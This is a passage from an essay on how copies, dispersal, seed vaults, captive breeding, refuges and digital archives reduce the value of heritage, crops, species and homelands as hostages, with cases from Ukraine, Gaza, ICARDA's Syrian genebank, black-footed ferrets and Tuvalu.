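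By March 2024 the library had spent £1.6 million on recovery, according to Assured (2024). Databarracks reports in *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026) that the cost eventually passed ten times the ransom demand and that recovery was still under way after more than two years. Databarracks sells recovery services, so it has an interest in such comparisons. Some of the money went on replacing old systems, which the library had already planned to do.

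It does not follow, therefore, that paying would have saved the library several million pounds. The gang could have sold it a key to the encrypted files, but a key would not have rebuilt the destroyed servers or made obsolete programs secure. The library would also have had only the gang's promise to delete the stolen records. Backups made it bearable for the library to refuse, and the gang had left itself less to sell by destroying servers.

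### Moving and sheltering the originals

Owners can also move original works away from danger. During the Second World War, Britain's National Gallery moved its paintings to a slate quarry in Wales. The 1954 Hague Convention, a treaty on protecting cultural property in war, lets countries register refuges for movable works. A refuge must normally be well away from military targets and large industrial centres, and its owner may not use it for military purposes. An enemy must then leave it alone except in rare cases of military necessity. Only a handful of countries have ever registered one. Germany's is the Barbarastollen, whose entrance carries three blue-and-white shields to warn off attackers.

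The shields also show an attacker what the country treasures. They help against an army that fears prosecution or disgrace, but an extortionist may use them to choose what to threaten.

Recent evacuations have often been improvised. On 15 November 2022, lorries took 51 modernist works out of Kyiv for an exhibition in Madrid, on the day of one of the heaviest missile attacks of the war. Russian forces occupied Kherson before anyone could move its art museum's collection, and they took roughly 10,000 works when they withdrew that November. About 500 ancient objects from Gaza escaped the later war because they had gone to Geneva for an exhibition in 2007 and nobody had found a safe way to send them home. In September 2025, aid workers had only hours to empty a Gaza City warehouse of finds from decades of excavations before an Israeli strike on the building, and they saved most of the collection.

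Evacuating objects can make people who might know where they are more valuable as hostages. Before Islamic State reached Palmyra, museum staff took away hundreds of objects. The fighters captured Khaled al-Asaad, who had run the site's antiquities for 40 years, and reportedly interrogated him about where the treasures were. He reportedly refused to tell them, and they killed him in August 2015. A hiding place protects objects better if the people left behind don't know where it is and the enemy knows they don't.

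Most of the cultural heritage that gets hit cannot be evacuated. By 23 September 2026 UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, had verified damage to 560 sites in Ukraine since the invasion, according to Népszava's *UNESCO* (2026). Of these, 164 were religious sites and 283 were other buildings of historical or artistic interest, together 80% of the total. The rest included 43 museums, 24 libraries and five archives.

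h.ua's *2185 пам'яток і 2686 закладів культури пошкоджено Росією* (2026) gives much higher figures from Ukraine's culture ministry for the end of October. The ministry counted 2,185 damaged or destroyed heritage sites, most of them of local importance, while UNESCO includes only cases it has confirmed from several sources. Only 48 of the ministry's sites, or about 2%, were completely destroyed. The rest had something left to repair, so accurate scans could be useful at most of them. The ministry's more urgent concern was to cover broken roofs and windows before winter.

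UNESCO had verified damage to 164 sites in Gaza by 24 March 2026. La Arena's *Importantes daños en Gaza* (2026) reports that these made up 76% of the territory's cultural property and that losses exceeded $183 million. Haberler's *İsrail, Gazze'de 325 arkeolojik ve tarihi alandan 208'ini hedef alarak tahrip etti* (2026) gives a different count, 208 of 325 archaeological and historic sites. UN Geneva's *World Heritage protection during the war in the Middle East* (2026) reports that UNESCO had confirmed damage to five properties in the wider Middle East war by mid-April, including the Golestan Palace in Tehran.

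Ukrainians have wrapped statues and shielded historic buildings where they stand. They have also sought legal protection, and in December 2025 a UNESCO committee added 19 more Ukrainian sites to its list for "enhanced protection", according to UNN's *Last year 307 cultural heritage sites were destroyed and damaged*. But Fan (2026), in *UNESCO and Lebanon Condemn Israeli Attacks on Heritage Sites*, describes damage to landmarks in southern Lebanon that already had stronger UNESCO protection. We don't know how many attacks the lists have prevented, so they may still help, but an owner would be unwise to rely on them.

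### Whether a copy lowers the price of a threat

Suppose a town would give up 1,000 to prevent the certain destruction of its medieval church. It values the evidence in the building at 300, having a church to use at 300, and having that particular church at 400. A scan saves 200 of the evidence, so the town would then give up only 800 to protect the church. If the scan also lets the town rebuild for 100, the town recovers the 300 of use for a net gain of 200, and the amount it would give up falls to 600. Better scanners might save more of the evidence, but they cannot replace the 400 the town places on having that particular church. The church is still a good hostage for an extortionist whose threat costs 15 to make, while a library of printed novels with copies in other cities would be a very poor one.

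In 1994 thieves stole two paintings by J. M. W. Turner that the Tate gallery had lent to an exhibition in Frankfurt. The Tate had excellent photographs of both, but it eventually paid more than £3 million to get the paintings back, which it described as payment for information. That was about an eighth of the £24 million its insurers had paid out. The photographs hadn't removed the paintings' value as hostages, though one case isn't enough to tell whether the Tate would have paid more without the photographs.

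In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) ran five experiments in which people read about an original object and a duplicate. They varied the kind of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and how the original and the duplicate were made. They found that an original artwork is worth more than an identical copy partly because people value the creative act that produced it and feel that the artist's physical contact gives it a special quality. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, even the closest copy falls short on both.

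Newman continued this work with Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith. *Study finds 'magical contagion' spreads creator's essence to pieces, adding value* (2014) reports their conclusion that people think of a Picasso sculpture more like a person than like a hammer. Young children also prefer some originals to copies. In an earlier experiment, Bloom and Bruce Hood showed children a machine that could supposedly copy objects. Those who had a favourite toy or blanket mostly wanted the original back, and a few refused to let the machine copy it.

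Rarity might explain part of the difference, since an original is by definition scarce. *The Vanity of Small Differences* discusses how hard it is to separate a liking for rare things from a belief that the artist left something in them. The distinction hardly matters to a collector who hopes to sell, but it matters more to a town under threat, which has no plans to sell its church.

None of these experiments measured exposure. Newman and Bloom's participants judged hypothetical objects and did not have to give anything up to save one. They also compared an original with its duplicate, which is not the comparison an extortion victim faces. A copy that is worth little while the original painting survives may be worth a great deal once it is the best record left. If so, the experiments understate how useful copies would be after an attack. A direct test would ask one group what they would concede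 to save an uncopied painting, and another what they would concede if a perfect copy were already in storage.

People's responses to past losses suggest that a replacement can become precious, which gives an attacker something else to threaten. Donors paid for the whole rebuilding of Notre-Dame. The Germans razed Warsaw's old town in 1944, the Poles rebuilt it with the help of old drawings and paintings, and it has been a World Heritage Site since 1980. Explosives destroyed the medieval Dormition Cathedral in Kyiv's Pechersk Lavra monastery in 1941, and Ukraine finished the present one in 2000. When a Russian attack set fire to its roof in June 2026, ICOMOS (2026), an international association of conservation experts, condemned the damage to one of the monastery's principal monuments.

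## Protected reserves of seeds, animals and people

Unlike a burnt cathedral, a field of wheat can grow back from a handful of seed. People therefore keep protected reserves, small guarded stocks from which they could rebuild a larger population or supply. A reserve may be a vault of seeds, a herd in a zoo or a bunker full of people.

A reserve saves much less than dispersal does. If a town divides its grain among ten barns and loses one, it still has nine-tenths of the grain. If it loses every barn and has only a packet of seed in a guarded cellar, it has almost nothing left at first, and how much it can regrow depends on the time, skill and land it has.

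Suppose the packet holds 500 wheat seeds, each seed sown yields 40, and sowing a hectare takes four million. If the town resows everything it harvests, it will have 32 million seeds after three harvests, enough for eight hectares. A country that needs a million hectares of wheat would have to wait for the seventh harvest and eat something else until then. The packet is therefore a good defence against a threat to wipe out the variety, but nearly useless against a threat to burn this year's crop.

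### The Svalbard Global Seed Vault

Plant breeders keep old and wild varieties because any of them may carry a useful trait, such as resistance to a new disease. *Genebanks at Risk* counts nearly 7.4 million samples in about 1,750 genebanks and other collections worldwide. These collections are vulnerable. In 2011 a flood in Thailand's national genebank destroyed some of its 20,000 unique rice samples.

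The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008, stores spare copies for other genebanks free of charge. It lies at the end of a 120-metre tunnel inside an Arctic mountain. Refrigeration keeps the seeds at −18°C, and the surrounding permafrost would keep them below freezing for a long time if the power failed. The depositing genebank dries the seeds and seals them in foil, typically about 500 to a sample. It still owns them, and nobody else may take them out. It has to test the seeds in its own collection periodically and send fresh copies when they start to lose the ability to germinate.

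The vault held 1,401,285 samples after its 70th deposit, in June 2026 (Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food, *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone*, 2026). Deposits from another 21 genebanks added more than 16,000 in October (Xinhua, *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022*, 2026). The vault has room for 4.5 million (张, *挪威斯瓦尔巴种子库新增逾1.6万份样本*, 2026).

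Only one depositor is known to have needed its seeds back on a large scale. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept 141,052 samples at Tel Hadia, near Aleppo in Syria, many of them from the region where farming began. It had already sent more than 100,000 copies to Svalbard when war broke out in 2011. Its staff sent three more shipments during the fighting, the last in January 2014, and had to leave later that year. By then Svalbard held copies of 116,476 samples, or 83% of the collection.

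ICARDA took these copies out in three batches and sent them to new genebanks in Lebanon and Morocco. It withdrew 38,071 samples in 2015, 54,356 in 2017 and the remaining 24,049 in 2019. The seeds from the first two batches germinated well, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019). By withdrawing the seeds in batches, ICARDA kept part of the collection safe in the mountain while it grew the rest. It had returned 71,229 samples by October 2019 and had 100,931 in the vault by February 2022, according to CGIAR's *Svalbard ‘doomsday’ vault receives additional ICARDA seed samples*.

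The regrowing has taken far longer than the withdrawals. Since 2016 ICARDA has grown more than 30,000 samples a year, and it expected the work to last until 2030 or beyond. Wheat is fairly easy to regrow, but insects carry pollen between varieties of faba bean and would mix them. ICARDA therefore grows such crops inside cages, some with their own bumblebees.

ICARDA lost only 1,657 samples to the war, or 1.2% of its collection, according to the Crop Trust's *An international rescue mission from Syria to Svalbard*. It would have lost 24,576 if Svalbard had been its only backup, but other genebanks also held copies, and ICARDA had rushed 13,939 otherwise unprotected samples to Turkey. The originals are gone. Looters stripped the site, according to a Syrian state news report in the Italian Trade Agency's *Rehabilitation of ICARDA’s Gene Bank in Syria Boosts Food Security* (2026).

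At least two armed groups had occupied Tel Hadia. They are not known to have demanded anything for the seeds, but if they had held the only copies, plant breeders all over the world would have wanted them back. ICARDA could leave the seeds at Tel Hadia behind because it had copies in Norway.

Sudan's genebank was less well prepared. It kept more than 17,000 samples in 35 chest freezers in Wad Medani. When the war reached the city, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces refused to let staff in to secure the seeds, and looters took the freezers, according to Global Issues' *Seeds of Survival, Amid Conflict Sudan Is Saving Its Agricultural Future* (2025). The looters may have wanted the freezers more than the seeds. The Crop Trust's *Sudan's National Genebank Begins Rebuilding as Famine Threatens* (2025) describes how scientists have since been rebuilding the collection. Sudan sent 982 samples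 to Svalbard in June 2026.

Ukraine has mostly been lucky with its seed collection. When Russia invaded, Svalbard held copies of only 4% of the 150,000 samples in Ukraine's genebank in Kharkiv, according to the newsletter Thin Ink. Early reports said the invaders had destroyed the collection, and *Why Gene Banks Aren't Enough to Save the World's Food* (Grescoe, 2024) still described it as an early victim of the war. But the genebank had more than 154,300 samples in July 2026, according to AgroPortal.ua's *Ukraine to Transfer 1,000 Seed Samples to the World's Seed Vault* (2026). It sent 773 to Svalbard that October, so the vault still has copies of fewer than one in 20.

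### What a seed vault leaves out

A vault like Svalbard's suits only some plants. "Orthodox" seeds stay alive for long, predictable periods if they are dry and cold (Asdal and Guarino, 2018, *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault*). The seeds of cocoa, mango and coconut die if they dry out. Farmers grow bananas and most potatoes from shoots or tubers, because seedlings would differ from the parent plant. Genebanks have to keep these crops as living plants or tissue, which need constant care. A blackout or siege could kill them, even if it would hardly affect seeds stored in a frozen mountain.

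Genebanks also lack seeds from many wild relatives of crops. *Review of Crop Wild Relative Conservation and Use* cites a study of 1,076 of these plants, which found that genebanks had too few samples of 95% of them and no seeds from a third.

Storing seeds doesn't preserve the knowledge of how to use them either. Bitter cassava, for example, releases cyanide, and people who don't know how to soak and dry it can poison themselves. Genebanks record where each sample came from and some of its traits, but seldom everything a farmer knew about it. Frozen seeds also stop evolving while pests and diseases continue to evolve, so a variety planted after 50 years in a vault may have no resistance to the diseases it is exposed to.

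### Frozen cells, captive herds and protected land

Biologists can keep animal cells in liquid nitrogen, but to produce an animal from them, they need a living female to carry the embryo. One example is the black-footed ferret, a North American predator that feeds on prairie dogs.

In 1986 biologists were capturing the last 18 black-footed ferrets in Wyoming. About 300 now live in the wild, according to Hindustan Times' *In 1986, biologists captured the last 18 black-footed ferrets* (2026). Apart from clones and their descendants, all living black-footed ferrets descend from seven animals.

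Seven founders can preserve most of a population's genetic variation if their descendants multiply fast. By the usual measure, N unrelated animals carry 1 − 1/(2N) of their population's variation on average, which is about 93% for seven. But a population with N breeding animals then loses another 1/(2N) of its variation every generation, so a reserve that regrows slowly loses more of what it was meant to save. Over ten generations, a population that stays at 20 loses about 22%, while one that stays at 200 loses only 2.5%.

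One of the captured ferrets, Willa, left no descendants, but in 1988 scientists stored tissue from her body in San Diego's Frozen Zoo. The cells contain three times as much genetic diversity as living ferrets do, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A cloned ferret has given birth for the first time in history*. To clone Willa, scientists put the nucleus of one of these cells into a domestic ferret's egg and implanted the embryo in a domestic ferret. The first clone, Elizabeth Ann, was born in 2020 and never bred. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) announced two more, Noreen and Antonia, in April 2024.

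Antonia had kits later that year, the first offspring of any cloned endangered animal, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Advancements for Black-footed Ferret Conservation Continue with New Offspring from Cloned Ferret* (2024). Revive & Restore's *Five years later black footed ferret cloning success* reports that Noreen and some of the clones' offspring have since had young too. Willa's genes came back into the population after more than three decades in a freezer. WyoFile's *Cloning of endangered ferrets moving fast making history* reports that partners have found more preserved cell lines, so other lost ferrets might also contribute genes. But the method depended on a common relative that could supply eggs and wombs, and many endangered animals have no such relative.

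Restoring the ferrets' genes has not restored their habitat. In 2016, wildlife managers returned ferrets to Meeteetse, where biologists had caught the last wild ones. Plague broke out there in 2018 and 2019, and by 2020 surveyors could find only one ferret. Managers released more, but plague struck again in 2023, and a couple of hundred hours of searching in August 2026 turned up none, according to *No black-footed ferrets found in Meeteetse* (Koshmrl, 2026). Plague kills both the ferrets and the prairie dogs they eat. Drought may also have contributed to the losses.

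| Reserve | Genes | Behaviour | Ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen cells | Those of the sampled animals | None | None |
| Captive population | Most, if it is large and well managed | Some, but captivity can erode it | None |
| Protected area | Most, if it is large enough | Nearly all | Much of it |

Captive ferrets have some instincts, but keepers put young ones in outdoor pens with live prairie dogs before release, because ferrets released straight from cages are less likely to survive. Whooping cranes raised in captivity did not know where to migrate, so for years pilots in ultralight aircraft led them south.

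A protected area keeps animals, their habits and their food together, but an attacker or a disaster can destroy all of them at once. By the late 19th century, China's last herd of Père David's deer lived in a walled imperial park near Beijing. A flood broke the wall in 1895, and hungry people ate many of the deer that escaped. Soldiers killed most of the rest in 1900. The species survived because European zoos already kept some, and the Duke of Bedford gathered them into a breeding herd in England. Their descendants returned to China in 1985.

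### Refuges for people

A refuge would save a few people who could rebuild the population if everyone else died, whereas the shelters of Switzerland and Finland are meant to save as many people as possible. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, argues that people should live in a refuge all the time. If they went in only after an alarm, one of them might already carry a pathogen that takes weeks to cause symptoms. Permanent residents would also be safe from a catastrophe nobody had foreseen.

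Jebari suggests about 150 residents aged 18 to 40, chosen by lot, as juries are, and replaced every year or so after several weeks in quarantine. They would live underground with a small nuclear reactor, hydroponic gardens, fish tanks and supplies for decades. Jebari compares the cost to that of an American missile submarine, which has a crew of similar size and costs about $2 billion, but says it might be ten times higher. At $2 billion, each place would cost about $13 million. That would be far too much to pay just to save 150 lives, so the case depends on the value of the generations that might descend from them.

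In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) propose "surface-independence" as the ideal for a refuge, meaning complete isolation from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. This would keep out both the catastrophe and any hostile survivors, but it would make feeding people hard. Someone who eats 2,000 calories a day uses about 100 watts. If plants under lamps turned 1% of the electricity into food, feeding 150 people would take 1.5 megawatts. Nearly all of that would end up as heat, which an underground refuge would have to get rid of through the rock, groundwater or ice. Baum and colleagues note that making food chemically would use less energy, although people might not enjoy eating it.

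Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, would accept less isolation for easier living. They want an island thousands of kilometres from large settlements, with 100 to 1,000 people, fertile land, high ground against tsunamis, a harbour and preferably no airport. One of their favourites is Kerguelen, a French territory in the southern Indian Ocean that has about 45 people at a scientific station and 3,000 sheep. It is 3,000 km from Réunion, and the round trip by ship takes 28 days. Its main drawback is a lack of large trees, so survivors might never be able to build ships and leave. Turchin and Green would add a bunker or a submarine base to protect people from short, violent disasters.

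Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, doubts that refuges would often make a difference. For a refuge to matter, its residents would have to survive a catastrophe and then help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could. Some catastrophes would leave too many survivors elsewhere for a refuge to matter. A 1979 American government study estimated that an all-out nuclear war would kill 35% to 77% of Americans within 30 days, and 20% to 40% of the Soviet population. Other catastrophes, such as a runaway AI, would kill the people in the refuge too. Submarine crews and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already provide some of the same protection.

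Beckstead finds only two proposed disasters in which people in a refuge might plausibly be the sole survivors, and even these look doubtful: an engineered pandemic and bombs that spread long-lived radioactive cobalt. In a famine or social collapse, a refuge would hold a tiny share of the world's surviving people and food, but having skilled people and supplies together in one organised, isolated group might help.

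Turchin and Green reply that very large catastrophes are much rarer than slightly smaller ones, so many of those that threaten everybody should be only just severe enough to kill everybody. In those cases, a refuge could decide whether anyone survives. This is a fair point about asteroids and volcanoes, but an attacker chooses how much damage to do and can search for survivors. Turchin and Green suggest that a hostile AI might not bother to hunt down small groups in remote places, though they admit that it could later do so.

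The engineered pandemic is also the threat Christiano describes under human fragility, so refuges are relevant to extortion. But nearly all the hostages would still be outside them.

### Settlements in space

A settlement on another planet would be the most isolated refuge, but it would count as a reserve only if it could survive without supplies from Earth. Until it could, anyone able to stop the supply ships could extort the settlers, who would need spare parts to keep their air breathable.

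Jebari takes 80 people as the smallest group that could repopulate the Earth. Scaling up an estimate for a four-person Moon base, a lunar settlement for 80 would cost about $700 billion to build and $150 billion a year to run. Cheaper rockets may have made these figures too high, but the figures leave out the industry needed to make the settlement self-sufficient. Nobody knows whether children could grow up healthy in the Moon's weak gravity. Baum and colleagues suggest saving money by adding refuges to missions that would fly anyway for science, politics or business.

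Current plans are a long way from self-sufficiency. Elon Musk has said that a self-sustaining city on Mars might need a million people. In February 2026 he said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon, which might take less than ten years. NASA also wants a lunar base, but its crews would rely on deliveries from Earth. Nobody has yet stayed on the Moon for much more than three days.

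Turchin and Green propose a cheaper test, which is to try building a self-sustaining settlement on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic. Crews practise for life on Mars at a research station there, but they go only for part of the year and can't grow their own food. If people can't sustain themselves on Devon Island, where they can at least breathe the air, they certainly can't on Mars.

Even self-sufficient settlements would help only against disasters that stay on one planet. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that some risks, such as unaligned AI and vacuum decay, would probably strike every planet together.

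Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at one in ten. On those estimates, about 60% of the danger would come from a cause that people on Mars could not escape either.

### Reserves as hostages

A reserve gathers something precious in one small place, which makes it an attractive target for extortion. It is worth less as a hostage if the original still exists.

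Suppose a region's crop varieties are worth 1,000 to it, and a vault could restore 90% of that value if the region lost them. If someone attacks the vault while the crops are still in the fields, the region loses no varieties but has no backup until it can send new copies. With a 5% chance of losing the crops in that time, the region's expected loss is 45, plus the cost of the new copies. If the crops are already gone when the vault is attacked, the region loses 900. An extortionist therefore gains most by threatening a reserve after a disaster, or by threatening the original and the reserve together.

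By 2015, the Svalbard copies had become the only ones within reach for much of ICARDA's collection. If a second vault had held the same samples, either vault would have been worth little as a hostage, unless one attack could reach both. But duplication requires more than another building, because seeds age and someone has to grow and test fresh ones for every vault. ICARDA's experience shows how much work that is.

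Secrecy has drawbacks. Jebari wants the location of a refuge to be a state secret, but replacing 150 residents a year would leave 3,000 former residents after 20 years who could reveal it. Baum and colleagues want a refuge to be both secret and accessible to people outside, but these aims conflict. A secret reserve, like Ukraine's hidden spares, also does little to discourage threats, so it is better to publicise that it exists and hide where it is. Secrecy is easier to keep when it only has to last for a journey. Middle East Eye describes a secret mission that got more than 2,000 Sudanese seed samples to Svalbard, and ICARDA kept its wartime shipments out of the news until the last one had arrived.

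Guards can make a reserve safer from thieves but make an army more likely to attack it. Turchin and Green warn that a refuge island with an important military base would become a target in a war. By contrast, a 1920 treaty bans naval bases on Svalbard and warlike use of the islands, so the seed vault there relies for protection mainly on its remoteness, its locked doors and the fact that many countries have seeds in it.

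Whoever controls a reserve can extort others without attacking it, by threatening to stop protecting it. In 2007 Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park, a rainforest reserve, in the ground if other countries paid it $3.6 billion. This was closer to a trade than to blackmail, as some critics called it, because Ecuador wanted the oil money and was not proposing to drill just to upset others. But a government with no interest in oil could have made the same demand, and donors would have struggled to tell the difference. Ecuador cancelled the offer in 2013, having received only about $13 million. Each country could hope that the others would save the forest, which made all of them harder to extort but left the forest unprotected.

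The people who guard a reserve may suffer most from protecting it. During the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, scientists at the Vavilov Institute looked after one of the world's largest seed collections while the city starved. Much of the collection was edible, and several of the scientists died of hunger without eating it.

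## Places, people and other goods that stay exposed

Farmers could have replanted whole fields from the seeds the Leningrad scientists guarded, but nobody could replace the scientists. The table shows whether people can move each of seven goods away from danger, divide it among several sites, copy it, regrow it from a remnant, or keep it out of an attacker's reach.

| Good | Moved? | Divided? | Copied? | Regrown? | Kept out of reach? |
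|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Painting | Yes | No | Only the image | No | Yes, but then few people see it |
| Holy city | No | No | Only its appearance | Its buildings | No |
| Coral reef | Only fragments | Partly | No | Partly, over decades | No |
| Language | Yes, with its speakers | Yes | Words and grammar | Rarely | Yes, if its speakers live in many places |
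| Secret | Yes | Yes | Yes, but each copy adds a risk | No | Yes, until somebody learns it |
| Living person | Yes | No | No | No | Partly, at a cost to the person's life |

One yes can be enough to protect a good, so counting the yeses would be misleading. Nobody can reconstruct a novel from one surviving chapter, but nobody needs to if libraries in other cities have the whole book. A secret has more yeses than a painting, yet it makes an excellent hostage, because the extortionist threatens to reveal it rather than destroy it, and each copy is another chance to steal it.

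Dividing a secret protects it better than copying it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret, such as a password, into five parts so that any three reveal it and any two reveal nothing. If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each part, the chance of getting at least three is about 0.12%. The owner can lose two parts and still recover the secret. The method suits a password that people seldom need, but not a law firm's files, which staff open every day.

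A language can sometimes be revived from a written record. Hebrew had almost no native speakers for well over a thousand years before enthusiasts began raising children in it in the late 19th century, and it now has millions. But the revival could draw on a huge literature and on many people who already read and prayed in Hebrew. Linguists with only a word list and a few recordings would have much less to work with.

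Coral can regrow too. Divers attach broken fragments to damaged reefs, and fast-growing corals may cover a reef again within 10 or 20 years, but a colony that took 400 years to grow will take about another 400 to replace.

### Why someone might refuse a perfect replacement

Suppose a museum could exchange an old vase worth 100, by whatever measure it uses, for a new one worth 110. A director who wanted only to maximize value would accept. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends a bias that would lead the director to refuse. A person can value the vase as the particular thing it is, and not only for how much beauty or usefulness it has. They can also value it for its connection with them, perhaps because their grandmother made it. Cohen briefly adds that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything.

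*Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes the bias as "non-absolute", so the director might give in if the new vase were worth 130. In that case, the bias is worth 30, which sets a minimum for what an extortionist can demand. If an insurer promised to replace a smashed vase with one just as good, Cohen's director would still pay up to 30 to protect the old one, while a director who only counts value would pay nothing.

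Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who only add up value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting an object's history as part of its value. On that view, the old vase was worth 130 all along. Which account is right makes no difference to the extortionist, because on both, destroying the vase loses 30 units of value that no replacement can restore.

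The philosopher Robert Elliot made a similar argument about landscapes in his 1982 essay *Faking Nature*. He describes a mining company that wants to dig up sand dunes for minerals and promises to rebuild them exactly as they were. The company claims that this will restore the landscape's full value, a claim Elliot calls the restoration thesis. By then, Australia's deputy prime minister had suggested that mining on Fraser Island could resume once the public knew more about the companies' restoration work. An official inquiry had already concluded that successful replanting was irrelevant if the aim was to protect a natural area.

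Elliot assumes for the sake of argument that the restoration is perfect and asks whether anything is still missing. If the council has to destroy a sculpture in someone's garden to lay a sewer, an identical replica won't fully compensate the owner. Someone who receives a Vermeer for their birthday will be disappointed to learn that it is an exact copy of a painting that no longer exists. In both cases, people care how the object came to exist, and Elliot thinks they can reasonably care about a forest's origin too. They value a wild forest partly because nobody made it. Elliot (1994) later argued more precisely that a restored landscape lacks the property of having evolved naturally, which depends on its past rather than its present features.

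Elliot concedes that a restored forest is worth much more than a mine, because it still has tall trees and many species. He also accepts that being natural does not make something good, since diseases are natural too, and that other considerations may sometimes justify the mine.

If Elliot is right, a threat can work even when nobody could see the damage. An extortionist might threaten to steal a Vermeer and leave a copy that no expert could detect. The owner would have a reason to pay even though the copy would look the same as the original.

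### Repair, adaptation and rebuilding

In *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, Light replies that most restoration is more like repairing a painting than forging one. If a lorry crash damaged the middle panel of a three-panel painting and a restorer mended it, few people would say the museum now owned a fake, because the panel would still belong to the same work. Likewise, a replanted patch of forest can belong to a much larger forest that has never been cut down.

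The value of a restoration depends partly on how much of the original survives. In 1972 a man attacked Michelangelo's *Pietà* with a hammer, and restorers at the Vatican reattached the broken pieces and filled the gaps using an old plaster cast. Light accepts the philosopher Mark Sagoff's argument that reattaching fragments preserves an artist's work, whereas adding new material makes it a joint work with the restorer. Removing invasive plants so that native ones can return is like cleaning a statue. Planting a new forest is closer to filling the gaps, though Light thinks its value may differ from the original's only in degree.

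Owners can therefore limit their loss even after an attack. If a town guards the rubble of its church, it can rebuild with the old stones, as restorers did with some of Notre-Dame's, and lose less of what it valued than if it had cleared the site. An attacker who can pulverise the stones has a stronger threat because the town couldn't reuse them.

Another reply is that attachment adapts. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases Cohen's bias on psychology. People become attached to things in their lives, even some of no great value, and breaking the attachment hurts. If this is the whole reason to keep the old thing, the loss shrinks as the pain fades. Suppose the destruction of a church causes a town grief worth 40 in the first year, and the grief halves each year after that. The total is about 80, compared with 800 over 20 years if the grief never faded.

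A rational victim should offer less to save something if they will get over losing it, but real victims may not. In 1998 the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson and their colleagues found that people overestimate how long bad events will make them unhappy. A town facing a threat will probably base its offer on the grief it expects, and so concede too much.

Some attachments also last far longer than grief. The Romans destroyed the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem in AD 70. Rabbis came to treat prayer and study as replacements for its sacrifices, but nearly 2,000 years later Jews still face the site when they pray. A holy city is an unusual hostage because an attacker who flattened every building would still leave the site, and believers could return to it unless the attack had made it too dangerous to visit.

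Worshippers at Ise count each rebuilt shrine as the same one, and carpenters finish the new shrine on a neighbouring plot before they take the old one down, so the worshippers don't have a loss to get over. But the inner shrine is said to house a sacred mirror, part of Japan's imperial regalia, which priests carry to the new building each time. No carpenter can make another, so an extortionist who understood Ise would threaten the mirror rather than the building.

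### What Tuvalu's digital record saves

Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 12,000 people, is trying to save what it can in case the sea covers its land. Its efforts show how much of a homeland could survive an attack on the land, though nobody is extorting Tuvalu. In 2022 Simon Kofe, then its foreign minister, announced that it would become the first digital nation. Global Voices' *Tuvalu aims to become a ‘Digital Nation’ amid rising sea levels* (2026) describes the project's three parts: a digital model of all 124 islands and islets, an archive of objects, stories and practices called the Digital Ark, and government services that could continue online if everyone had to leave.

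The model uses laser scans and panoramic photographs taken at street level, according to GIM International's *Tuvalu is growing into a digital nation*. Residents choose what goes into the archive. They have proposed recording how to build canoes and how to make the ball for a traditional sport, and woven hats and pillows were scanned at one workshop.

Tuvalu's online services are the easiest part to save, because a birth certificate or passport application works as well on a server in another country as on one in the capital, Funafuti.

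Tuvalu's statehood may survive too, but thanks to law more than to scanning. An international convention of 1933 lists a defined territory among the requirements for a state, and Kofe hoped that a digital replica would count as one. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice said that a state which loses one of its constituent elements does not necessarily cease to exist, according to IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025). The court gave no reasons, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out. PINA's *Sea-level rise will not threaten sovereignty or maritime boundaries* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration affirming that states continue to exist, and keep their maritime boundaries, despite rising seas. Neither principle depends on a digital copy, and both matter a great deal to Tuvalu, whose government earns much of its income by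 selling fishing rights in its waters.

Much of what Tuvaluans value about the islands can't go into an archive. Rothe, Boas and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Tuvalu*, explain the Tuvaluan idea of *fenua*, in which land, ocean, people and their spirituality are inseparable. They think digital links could keep parts of it alive among people scattered abroad. Maina Talia, a campaigner who became a government minister in 2024, told a newspaper that practising Tuvaluan culture in another country would be impossible. James Ellsmoor, quoted in PreventionWeb's *Tuvalu preserves history online as rising seas threaten existence*, warns that the digital nation may lose the parts of culture rooted in physical space and social interaction.

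Recording a skill doesn't keep it in use either. Pedro and Marinaccio, who both work on the project, interviewed a young person who wanted to preserve local hat weaving (*Hope in Tuvalu's climate change response*, 2026). Climate change was only part of the problem, because people in Tuvalu no longer used the knowledge much. A video could teach someone to weave, but only if they wanted to learn.

Talia also feared that the project would tell other countries it was acceptable for Tuvalu to drown. Elliot made the same complaint about the mining company, that a promise to save a copy can become an excuse for destroying the original. Pedro and Marinaccio reply that the project is about staying in Tuvalu, where online services would spare people long journeys between islands. Mortreux and Aselu (2026), in *Tuvalu's Digital Nation*, see it moving in that direction. Its staff now use drones and satellite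 positioning to track how the landscape is changing. The copy then helps protect the original, because it informs the government's decisions about where to build defences.

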